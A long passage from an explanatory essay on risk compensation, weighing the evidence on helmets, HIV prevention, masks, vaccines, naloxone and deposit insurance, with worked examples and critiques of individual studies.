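Studies of everyday cycling can follow people for longer, but the riders choose when to wear a helmet. In Bordeaux, Messiah and colleagues recruited 1,798 people who were borrowing bicycles for at least four months, and gave free helmets to a randomly chosen half. Roadside cameras recorded average speeds of 19.2 km/h for men wearing helmets and 16.8 km/h for men without them. The difference appeared only at sites where cyclists rode slowly, and women rode at similar speeds with and without helmets. The researchers concluded that helmets had led men to take more risk, though probably not enough to cancel the protection.

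Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, argue that this conclusion does not follow. The researchers had handed out helmets at random, but they compared people who chose to wear one with people who did not. They also had no record of how fast anyone rode beforehand. Men who already rode fast may have been more likely to decide they needed a helmet, which would be a selection effect.

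An invented example shows that selection could produce a gap of this size on its own. Suppose that 100 men ride without helmets, 20 of them at 22 km/h and 80 at 16 km/h. After a safety campaign, 10 of the fast riders and eight of the slow riders start wearing a helmet, and nobody changes speed. The average speed with a helmet is now

(10 × 22 + 8 × 16) ÷ 18 = 19.3 km/h

and the average speed without one is

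(10 × 22 + 72 × 16) ÷ 82 = 16.7 km/h

Helmets appear to make the wearers ride 2.6 km/h faster, slightly more than the gap in Bordeaux, but the true effect is zero.

Selection can also hide a real response. Suppose instead that the campaign appeals to cautious people, so that 40 of the slow riders and two of the fast ones put on helmets, and each of them then speeds up by 1 km/h. The average speed is 17.3 km/h with a helmet and 17.9 without one. Helmets seem to be linked to slower riding, although every wearer has sped up. In both cases, timing each rider before and after the campaign would show the real effect.

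The same person may also wear a helmet on some trips and not on others. Radun and his colleagues describe a man who rides slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and wears one for a long, fast ride at the weekend. *Risk compensation?* (Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert, 2018) reports evidence of this kind of choice from cameras and speed sensors fitted to the bicycles of 76 people in Germany. Trips with a helmet were faster but also longer, and helmet use had no significant relationship with speed once the researchers accounted for trip length, type of bicycle, age and gender. They suggest that people who expect to ride fast wear a helmet because they know the trip is riskier.

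Radun and his co-authors found that 15 of the 20 publications citing the Bordeaux study mistakenly treated it as evidence of risk compensation. Two members of the team had made the same mistake in an earlier report.

A helmet law can also change who cycles. Fyhri (2010), in *Bicycle helmets, risk compensation and cyclist types*, described a group of "speed happy" Norwegian cyclists who had more accidents and wore helmets along with other equipment. If a law leads slower, more casual riders to give up cycling, the remaining cyclists will be faster on average and may have more accidents per person, even if no individual takes more risk. Fyhri and two colleagues later surveyed 1,504 bicycle owners and concluded that such a shift was more likely than risk compensation to explain the apparent failure of helmet laws.

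### The systematic review

Esmaeilikia and her co-authors searched five research databases and found 23 studies with original data on bicycle helmets and risky behaviour. They judged that 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. For example, in collisions with motor vehicles in San Francisco, 37% of cyclists with helmets were at fault, compared with 55% of those without.

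This count makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Only three of the 23 studies, the Oslo experiments, observed the same people cycling with and without a helmet. Many of the others could not have detected compensation. One compared schoolchildren's helmet use with whether they smoked, skipped school or bullied others. Such a result suggests that cautious people wear helmets, and their caution could mask an increase in risk-taking, as in the second half of the example above.

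A helmet law provides a better test, as seat belt laws did for drivers. When New South Wales, Australia, made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore one rose from 25% to 77% in a year. Observers found that compliance with traffic rules also rose slightly. Esmaeilikia and her co-authors left this study out of their count because it had not been peer-reviewed, and some careless riders may have stopped cycling when the law came in. But if helmets made people much more reckless, rule-breaking should have visibly increased after such a large rise in helmet use.

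### A helmet in the laboratory

One of the two supporting studies measured risk-taking with a computer task instead of cycling. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people that they were in an eye-tracking study. Participants were randomly assigned to wear a fake eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. They then pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned pretend money, but the balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and anyone who had not stopped by then lost that round's money.

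In rounds where the balloon did not burst, the helmet group averaged 40.4 presses and the cap group 31.1. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about appetite for thrills and new experiences. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought safety to mind without the participants realizing it, which made them more willing to take risks in general. This would be an exception to Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safety measure before they respond to it.

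More presses did not necessarily mean worse judgement, however. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any point, a player who plans to stop after n presses wins on average

n × (1 − n ÷ 128)

which is highest when n is 64. Both groups stopped too early, and the helmet group came closer to the best strategy. Playing more boldly in this game costs nothing except pretend money, and it usually pays, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour in traffic.

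Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the finding with 40 people, half of them wearing helmets. Participants chose between two gambles with the same average payout, one of which always paid either 11 cents or nothing. The helmet group did not take more risks overall, and the two groups scored similarly on the thrill-seeking questionnaire. But the helmet group chose the riskier gamble about half the time regardless of how safe the alternative was, and showed less of a type of brain activity that the researchers associate with cognitive control.

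This failed replication is not decisive, because Schmidt and her co-authors used a different game and only half as many people. An experiment with 20 people in each group would miss an effect as large as the original about half the time. The indifference to risk is a new finding that needs replication.

### How closely drivers pass

The other supporting study concerns drivers. Ian Walker fitted a hidden distance sensor to his bicycle and rode around the English cities of Salisbury and Bristol, with and without a helmet and at varying distances from the kerb. He recorded 2,355 overtaking vehicles and reported in 2007 that drivers left less space on average when he wore a helmet. He suggested that they saw a helmeted cyclist as less at risk.

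Olivier and Walter (2013) reanalysed Walker's published data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. They also found that vehicles passed closer when Walker wore a helmet, by 8.5 cm before adjustment and 5.8 cm after adjustment for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb. They then asked whether a helmet led to more passes closer than one metre, a common recommended minimum. Such passes made up 5.2% of the total with a helmet and 4.1% without. After adjustment, the odds of a close pass were 13% higher with a helmet, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 68% higher, so the data did not show a clear effect.

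The apparent contradiction comes from how the two analyses treat distance. An average reflects the exact distance of every pass, whereas a one-metre cut-off treats a pass at 1.05 m the same as one at 2.5 m. Only 109 of the 2,355 vehicles came within a metre, which is too few to detect a modest increase in close passes. With a cut-off of 1.5 m or 2 m, Olivier and Walter did find a statistically significant difference. About 10% of drivers left at least 2 m when Walker wore a helmet, compared with 15% when he did not.

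Olivier and Walter argue that the reduction in passing distance came from passes that were already wide, so cyclists would gain no real safety by riding without helmets. They also argue that the original study was so large that it risked a false positive. The second argument is unconvincing, because a larger sample does not make chance differences more likely to pass a fixed significance test. It does make very small effects detectable, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

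Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that Olivier and Walter had answered a different question. They calculated that passing distances were 0.23 standard deviations smaller when the cyclist wore a helmet, and argued that this could matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum. If drivers aim to pass a little closer, the occasional driver who misjudges the gap may be more likely to hit the cyclist. This is plausible, but the data cover overtaking distances, not collisions, so they can't show whether it happens.

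The average shift seems real in these data, but its cause is uncertain. Walker was the only cyclist and knew when he was wearing a helmet, so he may have ridden slightly differently. Some drivers also believe helmeted cyclists are more predictable, so they may pass closer because they expect the cyclist to ride straight, rather than because they think the helmet will protect the rider. Walker's position on the road had a much larger effect than his helmet. Drivers left 28 cm less space when he rode 1.25 m from the kerb than when he rode 0.25 m from it.

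### Skiing

Skiers choose their own speed, and many ski because they enjoy going fast, so they have the motive and the control that Hedlund thought compensation requires. Studies of ski helmets have generally found fewer head injuries among wearers, but their results conflict on whether wearers ski faster or take more risks. Most compare skiers who chose to wear a helmet with skiers who did not. Expert skiers may wear helmets because they go fast, and nervous beginners because they expect to fall, so selection could bias the results in either direction.

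Injuries that helmets cannot prevent could help test for risk compensation. If helmets make skiers reckless, knee injuries should rise with helmet use, just as pedestrian deaths should rise if seat belts make drivers reckless. But a rise could also come from changes in who was skiing or in the slopes and equipment they used.

Publicity also complicates comparisons over time. Schmidt and her co-authors note that helmet sales in Germany rose steeply after a well-known politician survived a ski accident in which another person, who had no helmet, died. The accident probably frightened some skiers into slowing down as well as buying helmets, which could hide any tendency for helmets to make skiers bolder.

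### American football, ice hockey and rugby

The idea that protected players hit harder is most plausible in American football. Players wear hard helmets with face guards, and by the early 1970s many tackled by driving the top of the helmet into an opponent, a technique called spearing. A helmet protects the skull but not the neck, and some players broke their necks and were paralysed. In 1976, school and college football authorities banned players from making first contact with the head. Paralysing injuries then fell sharply, although players still wore helmets.

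The fall in these injuries is good evidence that head-first tackling caused many of them, though coaches were also changing what they taught. It is less direct evidence that helmets led players to tackle this way. Few players would ram an opponent with a bare head, so the helmet probably made the technique possible, but coaching and the wish to win also encouraged it. Even if nobody tackles any harder, a hard helmet can also injure the other player more than a bare head would.

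Canadian amateur ice hockey made helmets and face masks compulsory in the 1970s, and eye injuries fell. In the early 1980s, doctors reported more spinal injuries, and some suspected that players who felt protected were hitting each other harder. But researchers had also begun to record these injuries more systematically, which would have increased the count even if play had not changed. The sport then introduced penalties for hitting players from behind, so later injury figures reflect both the equipment and the new rule.

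Rugby players tackle without hard helmets, but comparing them with American football players doesn't isolate the effect of helmets, because any difference in how hard they hit could also come from the rules. Rugby players may tackle only the person with the ball, must try to use their arms and may not tackle high, whereas American football players may block opponents who don't have the ball. Some rugby players wear soft padded headgear, which protects against cuts but absorbs little of the force that causes concussion. A player who tackles harder because they expect the headgear to prevent concussion would be taking on extra risk with almost no benefit to offset it.

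### The remaining case for compensation

The cycling evidence makes it unlikely that riders cancel out most of a helmet's benefit by taking more risks, but it does not rule out a small response. The best experiments lasted only a few hours, while the regular wearers who rode faster with a helmet had used one for much longer. Many of the studies that found safer behaviour among wearers also cannot rule out that cautious people chose helmets and then became slightly less cautious. Gamble and Walker cite an experiment by Morrongiello and colleagues in which children took more risks on an obstacle course when they wore safety gear, so the response may be larger for some people and activities than for adults cycling downhill.

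Gamble and Walker worry that feeling protected could make people bolder about dangers that the equipment does not reduce. If a helmeted cyclist rides closer to lorries and one runs over their chest, the helmet gives little protection. A study of head injuries alone would not count this harm, so the helmet could still appear as effective as expected. Gamble and Walker's experiment is too unlike traffic to show that this happens, but the neck injuries in American football are a plausible real example, because helmets protected players' heads while players used their heads in a way that endangered their necks.

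Even if all of this is right, it is not a good argument for removing the equipment. The 1976 rule dealt with the dangerous tackles directly and let players keep their protection. Walker and Robinson similarly conclude that public health research on cycling might do better to focus on eliminating the danger than on reducing the injuries it causes.

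## Public health measures where the predicted response was mostly small

Critics of several public health measures have predicted that people who fear an infection less will take fewer precautions against it. Some of these predictions have been tested unusually well, because medical researchers can test for risk compensation in ways that traffic researchers cannot. They can assign a protection at random, sometimes without telling people whether they have received it, and check for infections instead of relying on what people say about their behaviour.

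People can change their behaviour a lot while offsetting only a little of a measure's benefit. If a drug prevents most HIV infections, people who take it may use condoms less and still catch HIV less often than before. Researchers can use rates of other sexually transmitted infections to check whether behaviour has changed, because the drug does not prevent them. Pedestrian deaths serve a similar purpose in seat belt studies.

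### HPV vaccination

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and can cause cervical cancer. The vaccine works best if given before people become sexually active, so health services offer it to young adolescents. Critics predicted that vaccinated girls would have sex earlier or take more risks.

*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) cites a systematic review of 20 studies that found no sign that HPV vaccination leads to riskier sexual behaviour. Vaccinated people were, if anything, less likely to have unprotected sex. A Cochrane review, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, used sexually transmitted infections as its measure and concluded with moderate certainty that vaccination probably does not increase sexual activity. But some individual studies are very imprecise. In one comparison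 of 493 vaccinated and 905 unvaccinated girls, the vaccinated girls had a 32% lower rate of chlamydia, with a confidence interval from 94% lower to almost eight times as high.

A Dutch study, *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, had less reassuring results. It followed 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17, about half of whom stayed for the full two years. Vaccinated girls had 19% higher odds of being sexually active, and the gap widened over time. They were also less likely to use a condom with a steady partner, although they had slightly fewer partners overall. The vaccinated girls also drank more alcohol and were more likely to use contraceptives, so the two groups probably differed for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. Girls who take the contraceptive pill have less reason to use condoms with a steady partner. The widening gap is harder to explain this way, though girls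 who already differed could also have grown further apart as they got older.

### Male circumcision

Three randomized trials in Africa found that circumcision reduced men's risk of catching HIV from women by about 60%. Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, warned that riskier behaviour could offset part of this benefit. They thought some men would want the operation so that they could stop using condoms or have more partners. If infections rise in proportion to exposure, a circumcised man would need 2.5 times as much exposure as before (1 ÷ 0.4) to cancel the protection.

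Mattson, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya*, found that circumcised men in the Kenyan trial did not take more sexual risks than men still waiting for the operation. The researchers took detailed sexual histories at the start, after six months and after a year, and scored them on an 18-item scale. Another of the trials did find that circumcised men had more partners and more sexual contacts, but both groups in that trial took fewer risks than at the start.

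Men in the circumcision trials knew whether they had been circumcised, but nobody yet knew how well circumcision worked, so they had limited reason to feel safe. They also received intensive health education, which *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* notes may have reduced any risk compensation. Traditional circumcisions usually come without such education, so the trial results may not apply to them.

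Later studies of circumcision programmes partly address this concern. A meta-analysis, *Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men*, found that most men kept up or increased their precautions. Some men took more risks because they wrongly believed circumcision protected them completely, and 30% to 40% of women in one Zambian study held the same belief. About two-fifths of the included studies had a high risk of bias, so a modest response could have gone undetected.

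Mathematical models suggest that risk compensation would only slightly reduce the overall benefit of male circumcision programmes against HIV if only circumcised men and their partners became less careful. The benefit would shrink substantially if all adults, including uncircumcised men, became less careful. A woman who assumes that a circumcised man cannot have HIV could also face more danger even as infections fall in the population.

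### HIV drugs in blinded trials

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Before PrEP was widely available, French researchers asked gay and bisexual men how they would respond to it. According to *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% said they might stop using condoms and 42% said they might use them less.

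The first large trials of the HIV prevention drug were blinded, so participants did not know whether they were taking it or a placebo. Both groups therefore felt equally protected on average, and any difference in HIV infections must have come from the drug and not from behaviour. But comparing the groups could not detect risk compensation, because they would behave alike whether everyone in the trial took more risks or nobody did.

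Marcus, Glidden and colleagues got around this problem in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (2013) by asking participants which pill they thought they were taking. The trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. Twelve weeks after enrolment, 553 believed they were taking the drug, 223 believed it was the placebo and 1,429 did not know. If feeling protected makes people bolder, those who believed they had the drug should have taken more risks, even if their pills were placebos.

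Among participants who had reported no unprotected receptive anal sex at the start, those who believed they had the drug were no more likely to report it later (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Within the placebo group, people who thought they were protected did not catch HIV more often than people who thought they weren't. Syphilis became less common in both arms, which suggests that participants reported safer behaviour truthfully.

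Marcus and her co-authors also found that people who believed they had the drug had reported more partners before they took any pills, an average of 12.8 compared with 7.7 for those who believed they had the placebo. Researchers who surveyed participants only during the trial could have mistaken this difference for risk compensation. Marcus and her co-authors suggest that some participants who were already taking risks came to believe they were protected because that belief made them worry less.

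The test is clever but limited. The researchers randomly assigned the pills but not participants' beliefs about them. Only 177 participants believed both that they had the drug and that it was highly effective, and the confidence interval for unprotected sex in this group ranged from a 70% fall to a doubling. Participants also received monthly counselling, and the researchers deliberately discouraged optimism about the drug.

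### HIV drugs in open use

In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 men at 13 English clinics to start PrEP immediately or a year later. The men knew whether they were taking the drug, so the difference between the groups reflects any change in behaviour as well as the drug's biological effect.

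HIV infections occurred at a rate of 1.2 per 100 person-years among men who started immediately and 9.0 among those who had to wait, a reduction of 86%. The earlier blinded trial had found a reduction of only 44%. Using that as the expected effect, the offset formula gives

1 − (86 ÷ 44) = −0.95

or an offset of −95%, as if PrEP had made users much more careful. But many people in the blinded trial had not taken their pills regularly. Among those with detectable drug in their blood, the reduction was 92%, and with this benchmark the offset is

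1 − (86 ÷ 92) = 0.07

or about 7%. The trial's 90% confidence interval for the reduction would allow an offset between −4% and 30%. Even the 7% may have nothing to do with riskier sex, because one of the three men infected in the immediate group probably caught HIV before starting the drug and the other two had apparently stopped taking it.

McCormack and her co-authors found signs that some users had become less cautious, but gonorrhoea, chlamydia and other infections were no more common in the group given the drug immediately. This may be partly because the trial admitted only men who had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again. The risk of HIV had not stopped them before, so the drug could not make them much less cautious.

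Studies without this kind of comparison group have found a larger response. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* contrasts two reviews. The first covered 18 studies, most of them randomized trials in which participants might have been taking a placebo, and found no change in sexual risk-taking. The second covered 16 studies of men who have sex with men who knew they were taking PrEP, and most of those studies found an increase in sex without condoms. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic for two years. They used condoms less and had many infections, but their number of partners stayed about the same.

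Infection counts from open use can overstate the behavioural response, because people on PrEP visit a clinic every few months and doctors find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. McCormack and her co-authors adjusted for the number of tests, but a simple comparison with the general population does not. But more testing would not explain why people report using fewer condoms, so some behavioural response among these men seems likely.

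*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* found the opposite response among heterosexual couples in Kenya and Uganda. The 1,013 participants had partners with HIV and knew they were taking the drug. The share of couples having sex without a condom fell from 65% to 32% in the month after they started, and it stayed near that level for two years. *Sexual Behaviors After PrEP Discontinuation Among HIV Serodiscordant Couples* found no change in sexual behavior when people stopped taking it. Knowing that they are protected therefore does not always lead people to take more risks.

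### Face masks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that wearing medical masks when they weren't needed could create a "false sense of security" and lead people to neglect other precautions. A letter to the BMJ similarly argued that masks could defeat their purpose if people stopped keeping their distance and washing their hands.

Mantzari and her co-authors found six randomized trials of masks against respiratory infections that had also recorded hand hygiene. The trials covered 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. None found less hand washing among people assigned to wear masks, and two found more. But three of the six gave masks and soap or sanitizer to the same people, so the effect of masks alone could not be separated out in those trials. The greater worry about masks in public was that wearers would keep less distance from others,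 which none of the trials measured.

*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers from the pandemic and found no consistent support for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people chose to stand closer to someone wearing a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or a greater one. In a field experiment, Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021) found that masks increased compliance with distancing recommendations (*Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*).

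The field experiments deserve more weight on this point than the laboratory studies, because most laboratory participants moved a slider on a screen or met a virtual stranger and could not catch anything. In one laboratory study, participants kept their normal distance from masked people and a greater distance from unmasked ones, so the mask may have removed a reason for extra caution without making participants bolder than usual.

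There is better evidence that mask rules led people to go out more. In *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) compared smartphone location data across American states and counties that introduced mask orders on different dates. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and made more visits to restaurants, where they had to take their masks off to eat. Of the ten studies of this kind that Millest and her co-authors reviewed, five found that people went out more under mask rules, four found no change and one found that they went out less.

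Governments often changed several rules at once, and people respond to local infection rates, so the mask orders may not have caused all of the extra trips. Yan and colleagues did not claim to know whether infections rose or fell as a result. Their study supports partial compensation but doesn't show a backfire. Governments may also have adopted mask rules partly so that people could shop or travel more safely, in which case some of the extra trips were a benefit.

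### COVID-19 vaccination

Desrichard, Moussaoui and Ofosu (2022), in *Reduction of Precautionary Behaviour following Vaccination against COVID-19*, surveyed 765 people in Britain about 14 precautions, before and after vaccination began. Vaccinated people did not give up more precautions than unvaccinated people. However, only 178 participants were unvaccinated, and everyone reported their own behaviour.

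A larger survey of 16 European countries, *The influence of COVID-19 risk perception and vaccination status*, found that vaccinated people reported significantly more social contacts. Vaccination may not have caused the difference, since people who expected to meet others may have had more reason to get vaccinated, and many governments were lifting restrictions as vaccination spread. If it did, the extra contacts could outlast the vaccine's protection, which the researchers warned would happen if a variant evaded the vaccine.

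Both studies compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, so they would miss a change in behaviour that both groups shared. If a successful vaccination campaign makes everyone in a country less cautious, unvaccinated people will meet more friends too, as in the circumcision models in which uncircumcised men also become less careful.

Surveys and experiments on virus testing also gave different results. Millest and her co-authors describe a survey at two American universities in which students who took COVID-19 tests attended more risky events, particularly if they thought that testing reduced their risk. A randomized trial of antibody tests found that learning the result, positive or negative, did not significantly change people's precautions. A test by itself protects nobody, so students who attended more events because they had taken one would have increased their risk without any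 gain in safety.

### Naloxone

The most disputed case is naloxone, a drug that can reverse an opioid overdose. By 2017, all American states and the District of Columbia had laws to make it easier to obtain. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared states before and after they passed these laws, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and theft but no overall fall in opioid deaths. They described this as moral hazard, but if it happened, risk compensation would be the more precise term, because the person who takes more opioids still bears most of the danger.

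People who survive an overdose may use opioids again, and some will return to hospital. Emergency visits could therefore rise because naloxone was saving lives, without anyone becoming more reckless. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged this possibility. But if the laws had saved many lives, deaths should also have fallen, and their data showed no such fall.

*A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites population studies in which naloxone access laws reduced overdose deaths by 9% to 14%. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* supported wider access and described earlier research as refuting the moral hazard argument. However, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic* found that deaths from heroin, cocaine and synthetic opioids rose after states passed naloxone access laws, and also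 after states restricted opioid prescriptions. The researchers suggested that drug policy was pushing users towards illegal drugs.

State comparisons are a weak way to test whether access to naloxone leads to riskier drug use. A state may loosen its naloxone rules because deaths are already rising, and fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, spread through different states at different times. A law also doesn't guarantee that people get naloxone. The experts surveyed in *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected only modest reductions in deaths from laws that rely on pharmacies, because of cost and stigma. If few drug users obtained naloxone after a law passed, the law could not have saved many lives or made many people feel safe. The evidence doesn't rule out some compensation, but it is too inconsistent to support the claim that naloxone backfires.

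### Why most of the predictions failed

For many of the people offered protection, the risk it removed had not been a reason to avoid the behaviour. Few teenagers consider cervical cancer when deciding whether to have sex. In Uganda, *Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Vaccination and Adolescent Girls' Knowledge and Sexuality* found that girls' perception of sexual risk did not predict when they intended to start having sex. The vaccine also does not reduce the risk of pregnancy or most other sexually transmitted infections. Fear of HIV, by contrast, had been a major reason for gay men to use condoms, which would explain why PrEP has produced some of the clearest responses.

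Counselling may have prevented some compensation too. At least in the trials, circumcision and PrEP came with repeated HIV tests, free condoms and advice, so it is difficult to know how people would respond to the protection alone. But the combined effect is what matters to a health service that will provide the same counselling. Taking a daily pill may also remind people of the risk, as fastening a seat belt might.

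People also cannot feel a vaccine working, and participants in a blinded trial don't know whether they received it. This fits Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safety measure to compensate for it. But noticing is not sufficient, because people know when they are wearing a mask, and most field experiments still found no reduction in physical distancing.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

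Mantzari and her co-authors argued that belief in risk compensation had become a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because it gave opponents a reason to delay useful measures. They pointed to the warnings about masks, to HIV prevention and to the systematic reviews of helmets. They called the theory a dead horse that needed burying and wanted researchers to abandon the term.

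Mantzari and her co-authors presented strong evidence that these measures do not usually backfire, but weaker evidence against a small offset in which riskier behavior cancels part of the benefit. They cited a meta-analysis in which PrEP users had about as many other infections as people taking a placebo or no PrEP, and they preferred randomized trials to observational studies because the trials were less prone to bias. That preference is normally sound, but blinded trials cannot show how people behave when they know they are protected. Open studies address that question more directly, though they are more prone to bias. Mantzari and her co-authors accepted that some people might compensate, and argued only that the effect was unlikely to cancel a measure's benefit for the population.

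Another reader replied in a letter to the BMJ that the public struggles to understand how much a measure reduces risk, even when researchers have measured the reduction well. The false beliefs about circumcision show why this matters, since someone who mistakes partial protection for complete protection may take much more risk than the protection justifies. This is a good reason to explain a measure carefully, but not to withhold it.

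It is also uncertain how much the fear of compensation delayed protective measures. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a Dutch study, says only that such worries may have delayed them. Governments had other reasons to hesitate over masks, including shortages and doubts about how well cloth masks worked.

In the PrEP trial, men who had to wait a year for the drug had 7.8 more HIV infections per 100 person-years than men who received it immediately. Among 1,000 similar men, a year's delay would lead to about 78 additional infections (90% confidence interval 43 to 113). This estimate already includes the effect of any extra risks the men on PrEP took. Withholding the drug to prevent risk compensation would have reduced HIV infections only if the compensation had offset more than 100% of the drug's protection.

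## Deposit insurance, bailouts and hedging

Drivers who speed because they have better brakes still bear much of the harm if they crash. The owners of an insured bank can lose no more than they invested, and the insurer repays the depositors if the bank fails. This moral hazard can make a risky loan attractive even to owners who don't think their bank has become safer.

Deposit insurance is meant to prevent runs. A bank lends out most of the money that its depositors are entitled to withdraw, so even a sound bank can fail if they all want it back at once. Depositors who fear a run therefore have good reason to withdraw their money before anyone else does. Insurance removes that reason, but it also removes their reason to watch what the bank does, because they get their money back even if the bank fails. Uninsured depositors can leave a bank that makes reckless loans, or demand more interest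 for staying, a pressure that economists call market discipline.

### The owners' put option

Merton (1977) treated deposit insurance as a put option in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*. If a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, its owners can in effect hand the assets to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, insured deposits of 95 and owners' equity of 5. It pays no insurance premium, and interest is ignored for simplicity. The bank can hold safe loans or put everything into a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with assets of 120 or 70.

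| | Safe loans | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owners receive | 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

The gamble is a bad investment, because it lowers expected assets from 100 to 95. But it raises the owners' expected payoff from 5 to 12.5, and the insurer pays 12.5 on average. The owners gain 7.5 of that, and the other 5 covers the drop in expected assets.

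Uninsured depositors who knew about the gamble would not accept these terms. They would recover only 70 if it failed, so to get back 95 on average, they would need a promise of 120 if it succeeded. That would leave nothing for the owners, so the owners would choose the safe loans.

Merton's contribution was to put a price on the option, using the formula that Black and Scholes had developed for options on shares. For a one-year guarantee on a bank with assets A and deposits D, the cost to the insurer is

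cost = D × N(h + s) − A × N(h)

where h = (ln(D ÷ A) − s² ÷ 2) ÷ s. Here s is the volatility of the bank's assets over the year, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With assets of 100 and deposits of 95, the guarantee costs about 0.39 if volatility is 5% and 1.89 if it is 10%. Doubling the volatility makes the guarantee almost five times as valuable to the owners, and if the premium stays the same, they keep the difference.

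A bank's owners have the strongest incentive to gamble when the bank is close to failure, because they have little left to lose and only a lucky outcome can save it. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. If equity in the example were only 1, the gamble would raise the owners' expected payoff from 1 to 10.5.

### Banks with and without deposit insurance

Merton's model shows that owners have an incentive to take risks, but not whether they act on it. In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) tested for this effect with data from 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The link was stronger where coverage was more extensive, where the government ran the scheme and where institutions were weak, which fits the moral hazard explanation. But some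 of the association could be a selection effect, because countries whose banks are becoming riskier may also be more likely to introduce insurance.

Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, found a better comparison in the eight American states that passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before the federal government introduced deposit insurance in 1933. The laws covered state-chartered banks, but the Supreme Court ruled that nationally chartered banks could not join. Insured and uninsured banks therefore operated in the same towns and lent to the same kinds of farmers.

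Calomiris and Jaremski compared how insured state banks and national banks in the same states changed after insurance began, and used banks in neighbouring states to adjust for general differences in growth between state and national banks. They estimated that insurance increased an insured bank's deposits by 31% and its loans by 25%. As a share of assets, its cash fell by about 3.5 percentage points and its capital by 2.6 points. Cash helps a bank meet withdrawals and capital absorbs losses, so both changes made failure more likely. The national banks lost deposits but increased their cash and capital ratios.

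The records also show that insured depositors stopped paying attention to their banks' risk. At uninsured state banks, deposits grew faster if the bank had more capital, and more slowly if it had lent out more of its assets or held more foreclosed property. At insured banks, these factors had almost no effect on deposit growth.

The timing of the laws in two states makes it less likely that a regional boom caused both the laws and the growth in state banks. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that never came into operation, then passed new versions that took effect in 1911 and 1916. State banks' deposits did not jump relative to those of national banks until the insurance was available.

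Much of the added risk depended on the lending opportunities created by rising crop prices. Prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919 because of the First World War, and insured banks lent heavily to farmers who were expanding. Differences in how much each county's crops rose in price explain one-third to two-thirds of the effects Calomiris and Jaremski found. A study of deposit insurance in a quiet period could therefore find little moral hazard, even if the same banks would take much more risk in a boom.

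The insurance schemes failed when prices collapsed after 1920. Their funds were small and had no state guarantee, and depositors lost money in every scheme except the one in Texas. Depositors had stopped watching their banks because they trusted a protection that was weaker than they thought.

Aldunate reached a different conclusion in a working paper that Calomiris and Jaremski cite. He compared three pairs of states and found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski object that he used only one year of data before each law and one year after it. Their own sample of nearly 11,000 banks over two decades is more convincing, but it contains no interest rates or direct measures of loan quality, so they had to infer risk mostly from banks' cash and capital.

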